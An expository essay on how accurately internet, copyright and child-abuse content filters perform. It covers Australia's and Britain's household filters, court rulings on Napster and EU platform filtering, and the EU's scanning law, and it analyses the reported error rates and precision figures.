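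Few families used the filters. By February 2008 Australians had downloaded or ordered 144,088 of them, and the communications department estimated that about 29,000 were still in use. Gilmore reported that the scheme was expected to reach 2.5 million households within 12 months. Meloni (2008), in notes from a hearing the next day (*Senate Standing Committee*), recorded the expected number as 1.4 million. Active filters amounted to about 1% or 2% of the target, depending on which figure is right.

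An official told the Australian Senate committee that a filter counted as in use if the computer kept contacting the vendor's website. He added that some people had probably tried more than one of the four products, so downloads overstated the number of families. The figure of 29,000 leaves out families who already had another filter, and it dates from only six months into the scheme. Stephen Conroy, the minister in the new Labor government, also had a reason to call the scheme a failure, because he wanted internet providers to do the filtering.

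He closed it on December 31, 2008, six months early. By mid-2008 the government had spent A$11.5 million on the filters, their website and the call center, and A$14.3 million on publicity, according to the Australian Senate's *Answers to Senate Estimates Questions on Notice* (2009). Both sums are far below the A$84 million budget reported in headlines.

Australia told every household about its free filters, yet few families kept one. The result doesn't show why, but it supports Justice Breyer's doubts about relying on parents more than the Supreme Court majority's confidence in them.

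### A perfect score on a known list

A filter on an internet provider's network needs no installation, and a child can't uninstall it. Before the 2007 election, Labor promised to make providers filter their connections. Enex TestLab, a commercial testing company, tested filtering products in a laboratory in 2008, then ran a pilot on live networks from February to October 2009. Six providers took part at the start, according to a parliamentary library paper (Parliament of Australia, 2014), and nine had taken part by the time Enex reported.

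On December 15, 2009, Conroy published the results and announced compulsory filtering of "Refused Classification" (RC) material, which is content too offensive for Australia's classification system to permit, including child sexual abuse. The news site Crikey quoted him as saying that filtering of "a defined list of URLs" could be "delivered with 100% accuracy." *Conroy announcement on filtering* (Richards, 2009) quoted his press release, which made the same claim about "blocking RC-rated material." The pilot supports the claim about a defined list but did not test the claim about RC-rated material.

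The defined list was a blacklist kept by the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority. According to the parliamentary library, it contained about 1,110 addresses. The providers loaded the list into their filters, and Enex checked whether the filters blocked the addresses on it. After some modifications, all the filters did. A filter of this kind only checks requests against its list, so any score below 100% would have meant the lookup was faulty.

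Such a score can't show whether every address on the list belonged there, or how much RC material the list missed. If the web held 100,000 RC pages, a hypothetical figure, a filter that perfectly enforced a list of 1,110 of them would have an underblocking rate of 98.9%. The test did help to check Google and Microsoft's warning that filtering would slow the internet down. With a short list, the effect was negligible for all but one of the technologies.

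In Enex's tests on other material, the filters blocked 78% to 84% of what they should have, according to Computerworld's *Mandatory ISP level filtering report released*. The table compares these results with those of the laboratory test, using figures from Irene's mailing-list post *Green light for internet filter plans* and iTnews' *Government ignores Enex warning on over-blocking*.

| Enex test | Underblocking rate | Overblocking rate |
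|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 2008 | 2% to 13% | 1.3% to 7.8% |
| Live pilot, regulator's blacklist | 0% | Not measured |
| Live pilot, other material | 15.35% to 21.2% | 2.44% to just under 3.4% |

The pilot's underblocking rates on other material are close to the 20% rate for the median filter setting in Stark's tests on random searches, although the two tests used different pages. Even the lowest overblocking rate was above the level that Enex called low. In Stark's samples of indexed pages, 1.1% were explicit. If that were the share of pages a filter should stop, a filter that caught 80% of them and wrongly stopped 3% of the rest would have a precision of about 23%. Irene also suspected that the six providers tested for overblocking had all used the same product, in which case the narrow range is weak evidence about filters in general.

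Conroy told critics, in iTnews' *Transcript*, that the wider filtering would be optional. That is a fair reply on overblocking, because the compulsory filter would have used only a list. But he was also offering providers grants to sell the wider filtering, and the tests of it gave the pilot's only results on pages outside the regulator's list. The wording of his press release covered those pages too.

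Enex acknowledged that a technically competent user could get around the filters. Providers could make this harder, but stronger protection tended to slow the connection more. Electronic Frontiers Australia complained in *Net censorship trial report brings more questions than answers* that a pilot with such modest goals "was designed from the beginning to pass."

### Why Australia dropped the plan

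The government dropped the filter mainly because it lacked political support, not because of its error rates. Neither the opposition nor the Greens would vote for it, so the government could not get a bill through the Senate. In July 2010 Conroy postponed it until after a review of the classification rules. By then Telstra, Optus and Primus, three of the largest providers, had agreed to block child abuse pages voluntarily, which removed much of the case for a law. After the election that year Labor needed the votes of independent members, and none of them supported compulsory filtering.

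In November 2012 Conroy gave up the plan. He instead used an existing telecommunications law to make providers block Interpol's "worst of" list of child abuse sites. This was a much smaller task than blocking everything in the RC category, and better suited to a list. Delimiter's *Finally* reported no known public complaints since Telstra and Optus had begun using the list in mid-2011, and no known case of a site wrongly added to it. The owner of an innocent site would have had every reason to complain, so the lack of complaints is some evidence that few sites were wrongly blocked. It doesn't show how many abuse sites were missed, since nobody complains that an abuse site is still open. Australia did not return to compulsory measures on a comparable scale until it set a minimum age for social media accounts in the 2020s.

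### Britain's unavoidable choice

Britain chose network filters that adults could decline. In July 2013 Prime Minister David Cameron announced that the four largest broadband providers, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, would offer them to all new customers. People setting up a connection had to say whether they wanted the filter, and the box for "yes" was already ticked. The filter covered every device using the home broadband, including phones and game consoles that a filter installed on one computer would miss.

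The British government's language was more careful than Conroy's. In its press release *Parents unaware of internet filters says report*, it predicted that filters would "help limit access" to harmful content and warned that they were "not a silver bullet." Such a modest claim is hard to disprove, and the government did not ask for evidence to test it. According to SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures*, the culture department asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, to describe how each provider had introduced its filter "rather than assess the effectiveness of the filters." In March 2014, a House of Commons committee welcomed the filters but called on Ofcom to monitor how far people could get around them, as ISPreview's *UK Online Safety Report Finds ISP Website Blocks Unsuitable Tackling Porn* (2014) reported.

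Ofcom reported that between 5% and 36% of new customers offered the filter had turned it on, depending on the provider. These figures exclude anyone who activated it later and include households without children. The trade site Netimperative reported that about 65% of Virgin's new customers had never seen the choice.

Ofcom also noted that the providers did not share their lists of blocked sites. The owner of a wrongly blocked site had to approach each company separately, and none offered a dedicated way to check how its filter classified a site, according to Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of 'Porn Filters'*. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, built a public tool for checking this. The group bought a connection from each of the main broadband and mobile companies, left the filters on their default settings and requested web addresses through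 every connection.

*An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters* (Rowe and King, 2015) used the tool's data to estimate underblocking at between 30% (O2) and 82% (TalkTalk), and overblocking at between 2% (EE) and 6% (BT). King worked for the Open Rights Group, but the data and software are public, so the companies could have checked the results.

Rowe and King's underblocking figures are much higher than those of Stark and Enex, but they measure something different. Rowe and King judged each filter against the company's own description of the categories it blocked, which for various companies included alcohol, dating, gambling and games as well as pornography. A filter could therefore score badly by letting through wine merchants' sites and dating sites. TalkTalk's 82% suggests that its filter blocked much less than its description led parents to expect,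 not that customers could open four out of five pornography sites.

In a later report, *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms*, Open Rights Group urged providers to move customers to separate products on each device, which parents could adjust to a child's needs. Australia had abandoned roughly that approach in 2008 because so few families used it.

### Did children in filtered homes see less?

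In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash measured outcomes using two surveys that paired children with a parent or other caregiver.

The first survey, in 2010, covered 11- to 16-year-olds in 25 European countries, including Turkey, and produced usable answers from 13,176 pairs of parents and children. Interviewers asked parents whether they used parental controls or other means of blocking websites, and 23% said yes. The children filled in a confidential questionnaire about what they had seen in the past year and sealed it in an envelope. The second survey, in 2018, covered 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and asked about the past six months. By then network filters were widespread, and 49% of the caregivers said they used the ones that came with their broadband or mobile service. Przybylski and Nash registered their analysis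 plan for this survey before collecting the data, which kept them from choosing a method afterward to suit the results.

The researchers expressed the benefit as the number of households that would have to filter for one more child to avoid exposure, which is 1 divided by the difference in exposure between the two groups. In 2010, 23.2% of children without filters and 16.5% of those with them had seen some kind of sexual image, so the number is 1 ÷ 0.067, or about 15. The percentages below come from the researchers' published counts.

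| Images or video the child had seen | 2010: no filter | 2010: filter | Households per child spared, 2010 (95% interval) | 2018: no filter | 2018: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 (14 to 23) | 36.2% | 32.3% |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 (20 to 37) | 26.1% | 25.8% |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 (18 to 33) | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 (51 to 153) | 7.0% | 13.6% |
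| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 (12 to 20) | 39.1% | 39.4% |

Przybylski and Nash had decided, by analogy with medical treatments, that a filter was worthwhile if fewer than ten households had to use it to spare one child. None of the 2010 results met that standard. In 2018 they found no significant protection of any kind, and teenagers in filtered homes were about twice as likely to have seen violent pornography. They concluded that filters were "entirely ineffective."

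The 2010 results can look better or worse than they are, depending on the measure. Przybylski and Nash stressed that filters explained less than 0.5% of the variation in exposure, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography new research finds* repeated that figure to the press. In the same data, however, children with filters were 29% less likely to have seen any sexual images. Filters also cannot meet the standard of ten households per child spared when exposure is rare. Only 3.7% of children without filters had seen violent sex, so even a perfect filter would have had to be installed in 27 households to spare one child.

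Age biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Parents of 11-year-olds were almost twice as likely to use a filter as parents of 16-year-olds, and 11-year-olds were far less likely to have been exposed. Filtered homes would therefore have shown less exposure even if the filters had done nothing. If the six age groups were the same size, this pattern alone would produce a gap of about 3 percentage points, nearly half of the 6.7 that the survey found. Without it, there would be one fewer exposed child for about every 27 filtered households, rather than every 15.

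The British survey avoids most of this problem because all the teenagers were 14 or 15, but it was much smaller. For exposure of any kind, the 95% interval runs from about 6 percentage points less in filtered homes to about 6.5 points more. That rules out the ten-point reduction Przybylski and Nash were looking for. It doesn't rule out the possibility that filters protect one teenager in every 17 households, so "entirely ineffective" is too strong. The result for violent pornography is unlikely to be chance, but filters may not have caused it, because some parents may have turned one on after discovering what their child was watching.

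Both surveys also relied on what people reported. A parent may believe a filter is on when it isn't, which would make filters look less useful than they are. The questions covered nudity in music videos, films and health information, much of which a filter isn't meant to block. A teenager who saw one image in six months counted the same as one who watched pornography every night, so a filter that greatly reduced viewing could appear to have no effect.

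This last point helps to reconcile the surveys with the product tests. If a filter stops 80% of explicit pages and a teenager tries to open ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, assuming each page is an independent test of the filter. The teenager may also see explicit images on a friend's phone. A filter can therefore do well on a test set and still make little difference to whether a 15-year-old has ever seen pornography.

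Earlier research was also mixed. Przybylski and Nash cite two studies using 2005 data, from before smartphones were common, that tentatively linked filters to less exposure, and a later study of their own that found no reduction in upsetting experiences online. They called for randomized trials in which researchers check by technical means whether a filter is running and what gets past it. Britain's providers were already introducing filters to millions of homes in stages, and could have run such a trial by offering them to customers in random order.

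## 2001 to 2022: copyright and content filters in American and European courts

The filters in Australia and Britain controlled what a household could open. A website or file-sharing service can also filter what its users post, and copyright owners were asking American courts to order such filtering years before either country acted. These filters usually compare each upload with songs, pictures or words that someone has already identified, much as Australia's network filters compared addresses with a blacklist. Even a filter that recognizes copies very reliably can block lawful uploads, because quoting a film or parodying a song is often legal.

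### Napster and the standard of zero

Napster let people copy music files from one another's computers and kept a central index of what each user offered. Record companies sued it for copyright infringement. On February 12, 2001, a federal appeals court told the trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, to rewrite her order against the company. Harvard Law School (2001) quoted its professor Jonathan Zittrain, who took the ruling to mean that Napster must police its index but that nobody should shut it down just because "the policing won't be perfect." Five months later, Patel kept the service shut, more or less because its policing was imperfect.

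Patel's revised order of March 5 required the record companies to give Napster the artist and title of each song, proof of ownership and at least one file name the song had appeared under. Napster then had to block every file containing that song. Napster (2001) reported that its filter checked the name of each file when a user logged in. By April 2 the company had excluded about 87,000 artist-title pairs, according to a later Napster filing. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Napster claimed to have blocked more than 1.7 million files, but that users were getting songs through by renaming them. Patel called the effort "disgraceful." Napster could not rebut her with a count of blocked files, because that count left out the files that got through.

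Napster next tried audio fingerprinting, which compares a file's sound, rather than its name, with known recordings. The company turned off file transfers around the start of July to install the new filter and fix its faults. On July 11, according to Pinsent Masons, Patel ordered Napster to keep them off until it could show that its measures were 100% effective. According to Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?*, she found a blocking rate of 99.4% insufficient. Napster's lawyer, Steven Cohen, put the error rate at only 0.02%, because the music industry's monitors had found 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files. He added that the engineers did not expect to ever reach zero errors.

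Napster's two figures have different denominators. Blocking 99.4% of the listed songs means an underblocking rate of 0.6%. Cohen divided the misses by all the files, including those that nobody had asked Napster to block. The government's expert in the library case, Cory Finnell, made the same mistake. If both of Napster's figures came from one test, about 29,000 of the files should have been blocked (174 misses ÷ 0.006).

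Russell Frackman, a lawyer for the music industry, replied that even one unauthorized song could reach millions of people. Some arithmetic supports him. If 1,000 users offer copies of a hit and the filter has a 0.6% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.8%. This overstates the problem, because a filter that recognizes one copy will probably recognize most of the others. Still, the record companies cared whether a song was available at all, and a filter that stopped 99.4% of copies could have left many songs available.

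The appeals court upheld the shutdown in *A&M Records v. Napster*, in an opinion by Beezer (2002). Patel, the trial judge, had first asked for a "sufficient percentage" of success and then said that the standard was to "get it down to zero." She had appointed a technical adviser to help her assess the filters, and had found that Napster could still improve the new one. Beezer explained that the zero standard applied only to songs the record companies had properly listed, and that for those Napster had to do "everything feasible." That is a more reasonable demand than zero, but Beezer did not say what error rate would satisfy it.

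Patel could demand near perfection from such a new tool because copyright law did not require her to ask what it could achieve. As the appeals court applied the law, a company that could police its system had to do so "to its fullest extent." The law made no allowance for a normal error rate, so the performance of other filters did not matter. The calculation also left out overblocking. None of the reported figures counted lawful files that the filter stopped, although the appeals court had recognized that Napster had substantial lawful uses. With transfers off, users could not exchange any lawful files.

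Three years later, in the dispute over the Child Online Protection Act, the burden of proof favored filters. Napster had to prove that its filter was good enough to let it reopen, and an underblocking rate of 0.6% was not good enough. The same rate would have been an excellent result for the filters in the later case.

### Finding an insult in other words

A European case raised the harder task of using software to find posts that expressed the same illegal message in different words. In April 2016 a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, along with her photograph, and called her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf." Facebook did not delete the post when she asked. A Vienna court then ordered the company to stop distributing her picture alongside the same allegations or others with an equivalent meaning.

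The European Union's 2000 directive on electronic commerce bars courts from making a platform monitor everything its users post, but allows them to order monitoring in a specific case. Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether an order could cover posts that repeated an insult or conveyed the same meaning.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who gave the CJEU an independent opinion before it ruled, wrote that software could find identical posts by any user without "an extraordinary burden" on the platform. The digital rights network EDRi, in *Fighting defamation online*, described this as speculation. Szpunar was more cautious about equivalent posts. According to a summary by the University of Milano-Bicocca, he thought finding them among all users' posts would take "sophisticated solutions," and he would have limited orders to remove them to posts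 by the person who had posted the original insult.

In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed national courts to order platforms to remove posts equivalent to one already ruled illegal. The message had to be essentially unchanged, and the platform could not be required to make "an independent assessment" of the wording. The court considered this burden acceptable because a platform "has recourse to automated search tools and technologies."

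The judgment cites no evidence about those tools and mentions no product, test or error rate. The Court received submissions from Glawischnig-Piesczek, Facebook, four governments and the European Commission. Keller (2019), in *The CJEU’s new filtering case, the Terrorist Content Regulation, and the future*, noted that no civil society group took part and that the judges did not discuss how the filter was supposed to work.

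In the Court's defense, its job was to interpret the directive, and the Austrian courts would decide what to order. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment does not mention tools. It only rules out orders that would require an independent assessment, so a national judge would have to narrow any order that software could not carry out. On this reading, someone still has to check that the software works. But the Court stated as fact that it does, and a busy judge could easily treat the question as settled.

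The judges also wrote that a defamatory post is illegal because of its message, not its particular words, but the text filters of the time mostly matched words. Keller pointed out that a filter for the three phrases at issue (the third was "fascist party") would also block news reports, political commentary and jokes between friends. Blocking the phrases only when they appeared next to the politician's photograph would cause fewer mistakes but require Facebook to run face recognition on other people's pictures. As far as Keller knew, no major platform had used text filters to block posts automatically before the ruling.

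The law firm Reed Smith (2019) quoted critics who called the Court's assumption "deeply flawed," including one who thought that sufficiently sophisticated technology "likely never will" exist. That prediction now looks wrong, because current language models are far better at judging whether two sentences convey the same message. A court could have a model tested on real posts, including news stories that quote the insult, before ordering a platform to use it.

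### Small error rates on a large platform

Keller also calculated how many mistakes a filter with a low error rate would make on Facebook. Users posted more than half a million comments a minute, so a filter that was wrong 0.1% of the time would make 720,000 wrong decisions a day. The 0.1% is only an illustration. The calculation also applies better to a filter that judges every post than to an order about one insult, since few comments contain the phrases in question.

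But a broad filter can block many lawful comments even at a far lower overblocking rate. At 0.005%, which a vendor could advertise as 99.995% accuracy on lawful comments, it would block about 36,000 of them a day. If one comment in 100,000 is unlawful and the filter catches 90% of those, it would correctly block 6,480 comments a day. Its precision, the share of blocked comments that are unlawful, would be about 15%.

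At the time, two of the three drafts of the EU's Terrorist Content Regulation would have let national authorities require platforms to use automated tools, both to find copies of material they had already removed and to detect new terrorist content. Facebook reported that its systems proactively detected at least 98% of what it classed as terrorist propaganda. Keller observed that nobody outside the company knew how much of this came from recognizing copies, which is much easier than judging new material. The figure also leaves out propaganda that neither the software nor a user noticed, so the systems could have missed far more than 2% of the total.

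All three drafts also called for people to check the filters' decisions, at least where context mattered. Keller saw a conflict with the 2019 judgment. If a court may not order a platform to assess posts independently, it apparently may not order human review either, so it could require a filter but not the most obvious way to correct the filter's mistakes.

### What Article 17 assumed about fingerprinting

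In September 2016 the European Commission proposed requiring large sharing services such as YouTube to use content recognition tools to protect copyright. *Opinion of Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe* (2021) reports that the Commission's impact assessment stressed that fingerprinting was effective against unauthorized copies and increasingly available on the market, and spent several pages on the tools and their providers. Some platforms had used fingerprinting voluntarily since the second half of the 2000s. Saugmandsgaard Øe also cites the assessment as a sign that lawmakers knew about the risk of overblocking, but he reports no error rate from it.

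A fingerprinting tool reduces a recording or video to some of its characteristic features and stores the result in a database. It then reduces each upload in the same way and looks for a match. Hash matching finds only exact copies of a file, while fingerprinting can recognize a few seconds of a song, or a film that someone has sped up or mirrored. When YouTube's tool, Content ID, finds a match, the copyright owner can block the video, leave it up and track its audience, or collect money from advertisements on it.

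Long experience with such a tool can show that it recognizes songs, but as Saugmandsgaard Øe put it, these tools "detect content and not copyright infringements." In 2021 they could not detect whether a clip was part of a review or a parody. Making them better at recognizing short extracts can increase overblocking, because quotations are often short. Content ID can also match melodies. If a record company registers its recording of a Chopin nocturne, the tool may flag an amateur pianist playing it at home, although Chopin's music has long been free for anyone to perform.

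The final directive, adopted in April 2019, no longer mentioned recognition tools. Under Article 17, a platform is liable for unauthorized copyrighted uploads unless it has made "best efforts" to obtain permission and to keep out the works that owners have identified. The European Parliament told the public that the law did not require upload filters, but conceded that large platforms might choose them. Saugmandsgaard Øe considered filters unavoidable in many cases, citing an estimate that YouTube would need about 70,000 full-time employees to review the 432,000 hours of video it received each day. The CJEU later agreed that there appeared to be no valid alternative to automated tools, according to The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022).

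Article 17 also prohibits platforms from blocking lawful uploads, and it specifically protects quotation, criticism, parody and similar uses. Poland asked the Court to annul the filtering provisions, arguing that this protection was unrealistic because filtering tools could not recognize parody.

### A filter that distinguishes "adequately"

The CJEU upheld Article 17 in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). It accepted that the law in practice forced platforms to filter and so limited free expression, but found the safeguards sufficient. Under the central test, as given in the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), a filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" violates freedom of expression. Platforms also cannot be required to block uploads if they would have to make an independent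 assessment to establish that the content is unlawful.

The Court had used the same test in 2012 to reject a general copyright filter for the social network Netlog. It had no error rate in that case either, but it counted the possibility of blocking lawful posts against the filter. Because Article 17 forbids platforms to use filters that block lawful uploads, the judges could uphold it without evidence that any existing filter met that standard. The Loudoun County library board had similarly maintained that its policy did not block protected speech, while admitting that no software could avoid blocking it.

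The Court set no maximum error rate, and the usual measures could make a very bad filter look adequate. Suppose that a platform receives 10 million uploads and blocks every one that matches a protected work:

| Type of upload | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Contains no protected work | 9,900,000 | 0 |
| Uses a protected work unlawfully | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Uses a protected work lawfully | 10,000 | 10,000 |

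A hypothetical filter could have an underblocking rate of zero, a precision of 90% and an overblocking rate of about 0.1%, yet block every quotation and parody that Article 17 is supposed to protect. To find out whether a filter distinguishes adequately between lawful and unlawful content, an examiner has to calculate the overblocking rate for those quotations and parodies alone, which in this example is 100%.

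Measuring how often a filter blocks lawful uses requires a random sample of uploads that contain protected works, taken before the filter removes anything. Copyright lawyers would judge each upload without knowing whether the filter blocked it. They would sometimes disagree, partly because exceptions to copyright differ between countries, and the examiner should report how often. The sample also has to be large, because even if a filter blocked none of 300 lawful uses, its true overblocking rate for such uses could be as high as about 1%.

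To make the task easier, Saugmandsgaard Øe proposed that platforms automatically block only uploads that were identical or nearly identical to a protected work, such as a complete film in a different format. They would leave up short extracts and reworked material, where an exception might reasonably apply. Engineers could do this by setting a threshold for how much of an upload must match, and users could flag a lawful use when uploading. France objected that length alone cannot determine whether something is a quotation. Saugmandsgaard Øe answered that the threshold only had to leave a margin for doubtful cases.

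He also read the directive as treating wrongly blocked lawful uploads as a more serious error than missed infringements, which gives engineers some guidance on where to set the threshold. He would bar platforms from using a tool for any type of work it could not filter without a "significant" false-positive rate, but he would tolerate a "negligible" number of mistakes. He gave no figure for either term. Newer AI models can use context that fingerprinting ignores, so a platform might now leave fewer infringements online without blocking more parodies. Only a test like the one above could confirm this.

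### Why disputes are a poor count of errors

YouTube publishes figures on how often uploaders dispute Content ID's claims and how often they win. These figures are useful for judging the appeals process but of little use for judging the filter's accuracy. Suppose a filter makes a million claims, users dispute 10,000 and half of the disputes succeed. If every undisputed claim was correct, 0.5% of all claims were wrong. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones, 50% of all claims were wrong. The dispute figures are consistent with any error rate in that range.

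Many people with a valid objection probably never make it. Saugmandsgaard Øe cited research from Europe and the United States showing that users tend not to assert their rights, and he thought many would not know enough law to judge whether they had a case. Delay also discourages them, because a parody of a political scandal may be worthless by the time someone reviews the complaint. When a claim only diverts advertising money and leaves the video up, an amateur may not care enough to object. Library patrons had been similarly reluctant to ask for unblocking.

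Successful disputes can also exaggerate the number of errors. A copyright owner may drop a valid claim that the software correctly identified, because a short clip isn't worth an argument or because the owner is content to let fans use its work. France told the CJEU that film companies generally tolerated extracts several minutes long in return for a share of the advertising revenue. The total number of disputes is no better a measure of errors, because people who know they have infringed may file disputes too.

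Disputes also leave out underblocking, because no uploader complains when a filter misses an infringing video. An independent auditor could estimate both kinds of error from a random sample of blocked and permitted uploads, but only the platforms have the blocked ones. Article 17 entitles users' organizations to "adequate information" about how the platforms' copyright measures work, for use in the Commission's talks on best practices, but it does not explicitly require this information to include error rates.

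## 2018 to 2026: accuracy claims for scanning messages for child abuse material

The technology that finds copied songs can also find copies of photographs of child sexual abuse, and several large companies use it to scan private messages. This scanning became legally doubtful in the European Union on December 21, 2020, when the EU's rules on confidential communications began to cover webmail and messaging apps. In July 2021, the EU passed a temporary exemption that let companies keep scanning voluntarily. Its successor, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), gives this history in its recitals.

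In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a permanent law under which authorities could order companies to scan. Critics call it Chat Control. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)209* (2022) argued that voluntary action had "proven insufficient" and that the quality of companies' reports varied considerably. The proposal covered three tasks:

- **Matching known images.** Software reduces each image to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already identified as abuse. PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, can also match a slightly altered image, much as copyright fingerprinting does.
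- **Classifying new images.** A model trained on labeled examples estimates whether an image that nobody has reviewed shows abuse.
- **Detecting grooming.** Software scores a text conversation for signs that an adult is approaching a child in order to abuse them, and a moderator reads those with high scores.

These tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but people often conflate them in public debate. In an infographic covering all three, the European Commission (2023) stated that the accuracy of existing technologies "can reach 99.9%." The Commission's later reviews of the temporary law give a separate figure for each task, and every figure comes from someone who helped develop the tool or operates it.

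| Task | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | 1 false match in 50 billion | Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA |
| New images | 99% precision, 0.1% overblocking rate | Thorn, which makes the classifier |
| Grooming | 87% "accuracy" | Yubo, a social app, for its own service |

### Where "1 in 50 billion" came from

The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), the second of the two reviews, gives PhotoDNA's false-match rate as no more than 1 in 50 billion, "on the basis of testing." Its source is Farid's testimony to a U.S. House of Representatives committee, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), which gave "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" but neither described nor cited a test. Microsoft may well have tested the tool, but the testimony does not support the Commission's added phrase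 "on the basis of testing." A House committee made a similar change in 1998, when it left "for all we know" out of a Supreme Court quotation about telephone access controls.

Farid also did not explain what the 50 billion refers to. If it refers to images, the 9.6 billion items that Microsoft scanned worldwide in 2024 would produce about one false match every five years. If it refers to comparisons between one image and one hash, checking each image against a list of a million hashes would produce a false match for about 1 in 50,000 images, or 192,000 false matches a year.

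The best evidence from actual use is Google's. Its reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items that hash matching flagged on its EU services in 2023, and 10 of 1,834 in 2024. Precision was about 99% in both years, which is very good for material this rare.

Chance matches can't easily explain the ten errors. At an error rate of 1 in 50 billion, Google would have had to scan about 500 billion items to get that many, more than 50 times what Microsoft scanned worldwide. Google may use other matching tools with higher error rates, but the list of known images is another likely source of mistakes, because a match doesn't show that the listed image belonged there. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023), the earlier review, noted that the EU has no common list of hashes confirmed as illegal there, and that American and European definitions differ.

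American appeals courts have disagreed about whether a match is enough to let police open a flagged file without a warrant. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit allowed this, relying on a lower court's finding that hash matching was highly reliable. The Ninth Circuit, in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), and the Second Circuit, in *United States v. Maher* (2024), held that a match alone did not let police open a file that no Google employee had opened. The Second Circuit still admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Under the later rulings, the exact error rate matters less because a judge can consider the match before anyone in government looks at the file.

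### A precision figure from a product announcement

For new images, both of the Commission's reviews quote Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds detection software. The Commission wrote that Thorn's classifier can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate." The source is a May 2021 announcement that Thorn's tool had become available to more platforms through Amazon's cloud marketplace. The Commission does not describe a test set or say what share of abuse images the classifier misses.

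Thorn also supported the legislation, calling the proposal "groundbreaking" in *Protecting Children from Sexual Abuse* (2022). A European Parliament committee later asked for a briefing on the companies involved in preparing the proposal, with special attention to Thorn, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2023). Thorn's interest is a good reason to want a second source for its figure, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

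The claimed figures also depend on how much of the test set shows abuse. Even a classifier that missed nothing could combine 99% precision with a 0.1% overblocking rate only if at least 9% of the images it examined showed abuse. In 2024 Microsoft identified abuse in about 26,000 of its 9.6 billion items, or one in 370,000. The true share is higher, because Microsoft certainly missed some, but it is far below 9%.

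At an overblocking rate of 0.1%, a classifier run on all of Microsoft's items would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of them. If it also found 260,000 abuse images, ten times as many as Microsoft identified, its precision would be under 3%. To reach 99% precision, it could wrongly flag only about one item in 3.7 million. An operator can reduce wrong flags by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more abuse.

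LinkedIn's figures show how scanning software can wrongly flag very few acceptable files and still be wrong about most of the files it flags. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn scanned 8 million images and videos from the EU. Its reviewers examined 75 files as possible abuse material and confirmed 31. If software flagged all 75, it wrongly flagged only about one acceptable file in 180,000, but 44 of its 75 flags were wrong. LinkedIn's official error rate was 0%, because it was based on successful appeals and nobody had appealed.

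Human review can keep such mistakes from reaching the police, and it would need a fairly small staff. At ten seconds each, reviewing 9.6 million flagged images would take about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for 13 or 14 people. The greater burden would fall on users, because strangers would look at millions of their lawful private pictures.

### What 87% means for grooming

Yubo's figure measures precision, the share of flags that were correct, though it isn't labeled that way. In 2024, Yubo's moderators confirmed 87% of the conversations that the software flagged as grooming. In 2023, they took no action on 20% of flags. Precision this high is useful to a moderation team, but it doesn't show how many groomers the software missed. Precision may also be lower on a general messaging service, where a smaller share of conversations might involve an adult pursuing a child.

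The Commission also cites a 2025 review of academic research in which machine learning classified 92% of cases correctly. If fewer than 8% of conversations involved grooming, a program that never flagged anything would be correct more often.

EU law lets software that scans text look only for patterns that point to abuse, and the software must not be able to "deduce the substance" of a conversation. This protects privacy, but it may exclude the most accurate tools. Current language models interpret what people write to distinguish a groomer who asks a child to keep a secret from an aunt who asks the same while planning a birthday party.

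In its own assessment of the proposal, the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2023) found that tools for known material were accurate, while those for new material and grooming were "of substantially lower accuracy." The Internet Watch Foundation objected in *Study ‘risks decades of progress’ in fight against child sexual abuse online* (2023) that the researchers had consulted too few people and misunderstood key technical issues. The foundation runs Europe's largest hotline for removing such material, so its technical criticism deserves attention, but the companies' later figures fit the researchers' ranking. Google's reviewers rejected about one hash match in 180 in 2024, while Yubo's moderators took no action on about one flag in eight.

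### Error rates that nobody can compare

The temporary law required companies to report the number and share of false positives for each technology they used. None of the five companies that reported for 2023 and 2024 gave separate figures for each technology, and they used different methods to calculate the figures they gave.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
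| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers rejected |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Restrictions reversed after an appeal |
| Microsoft | None | None | Insufficient data |

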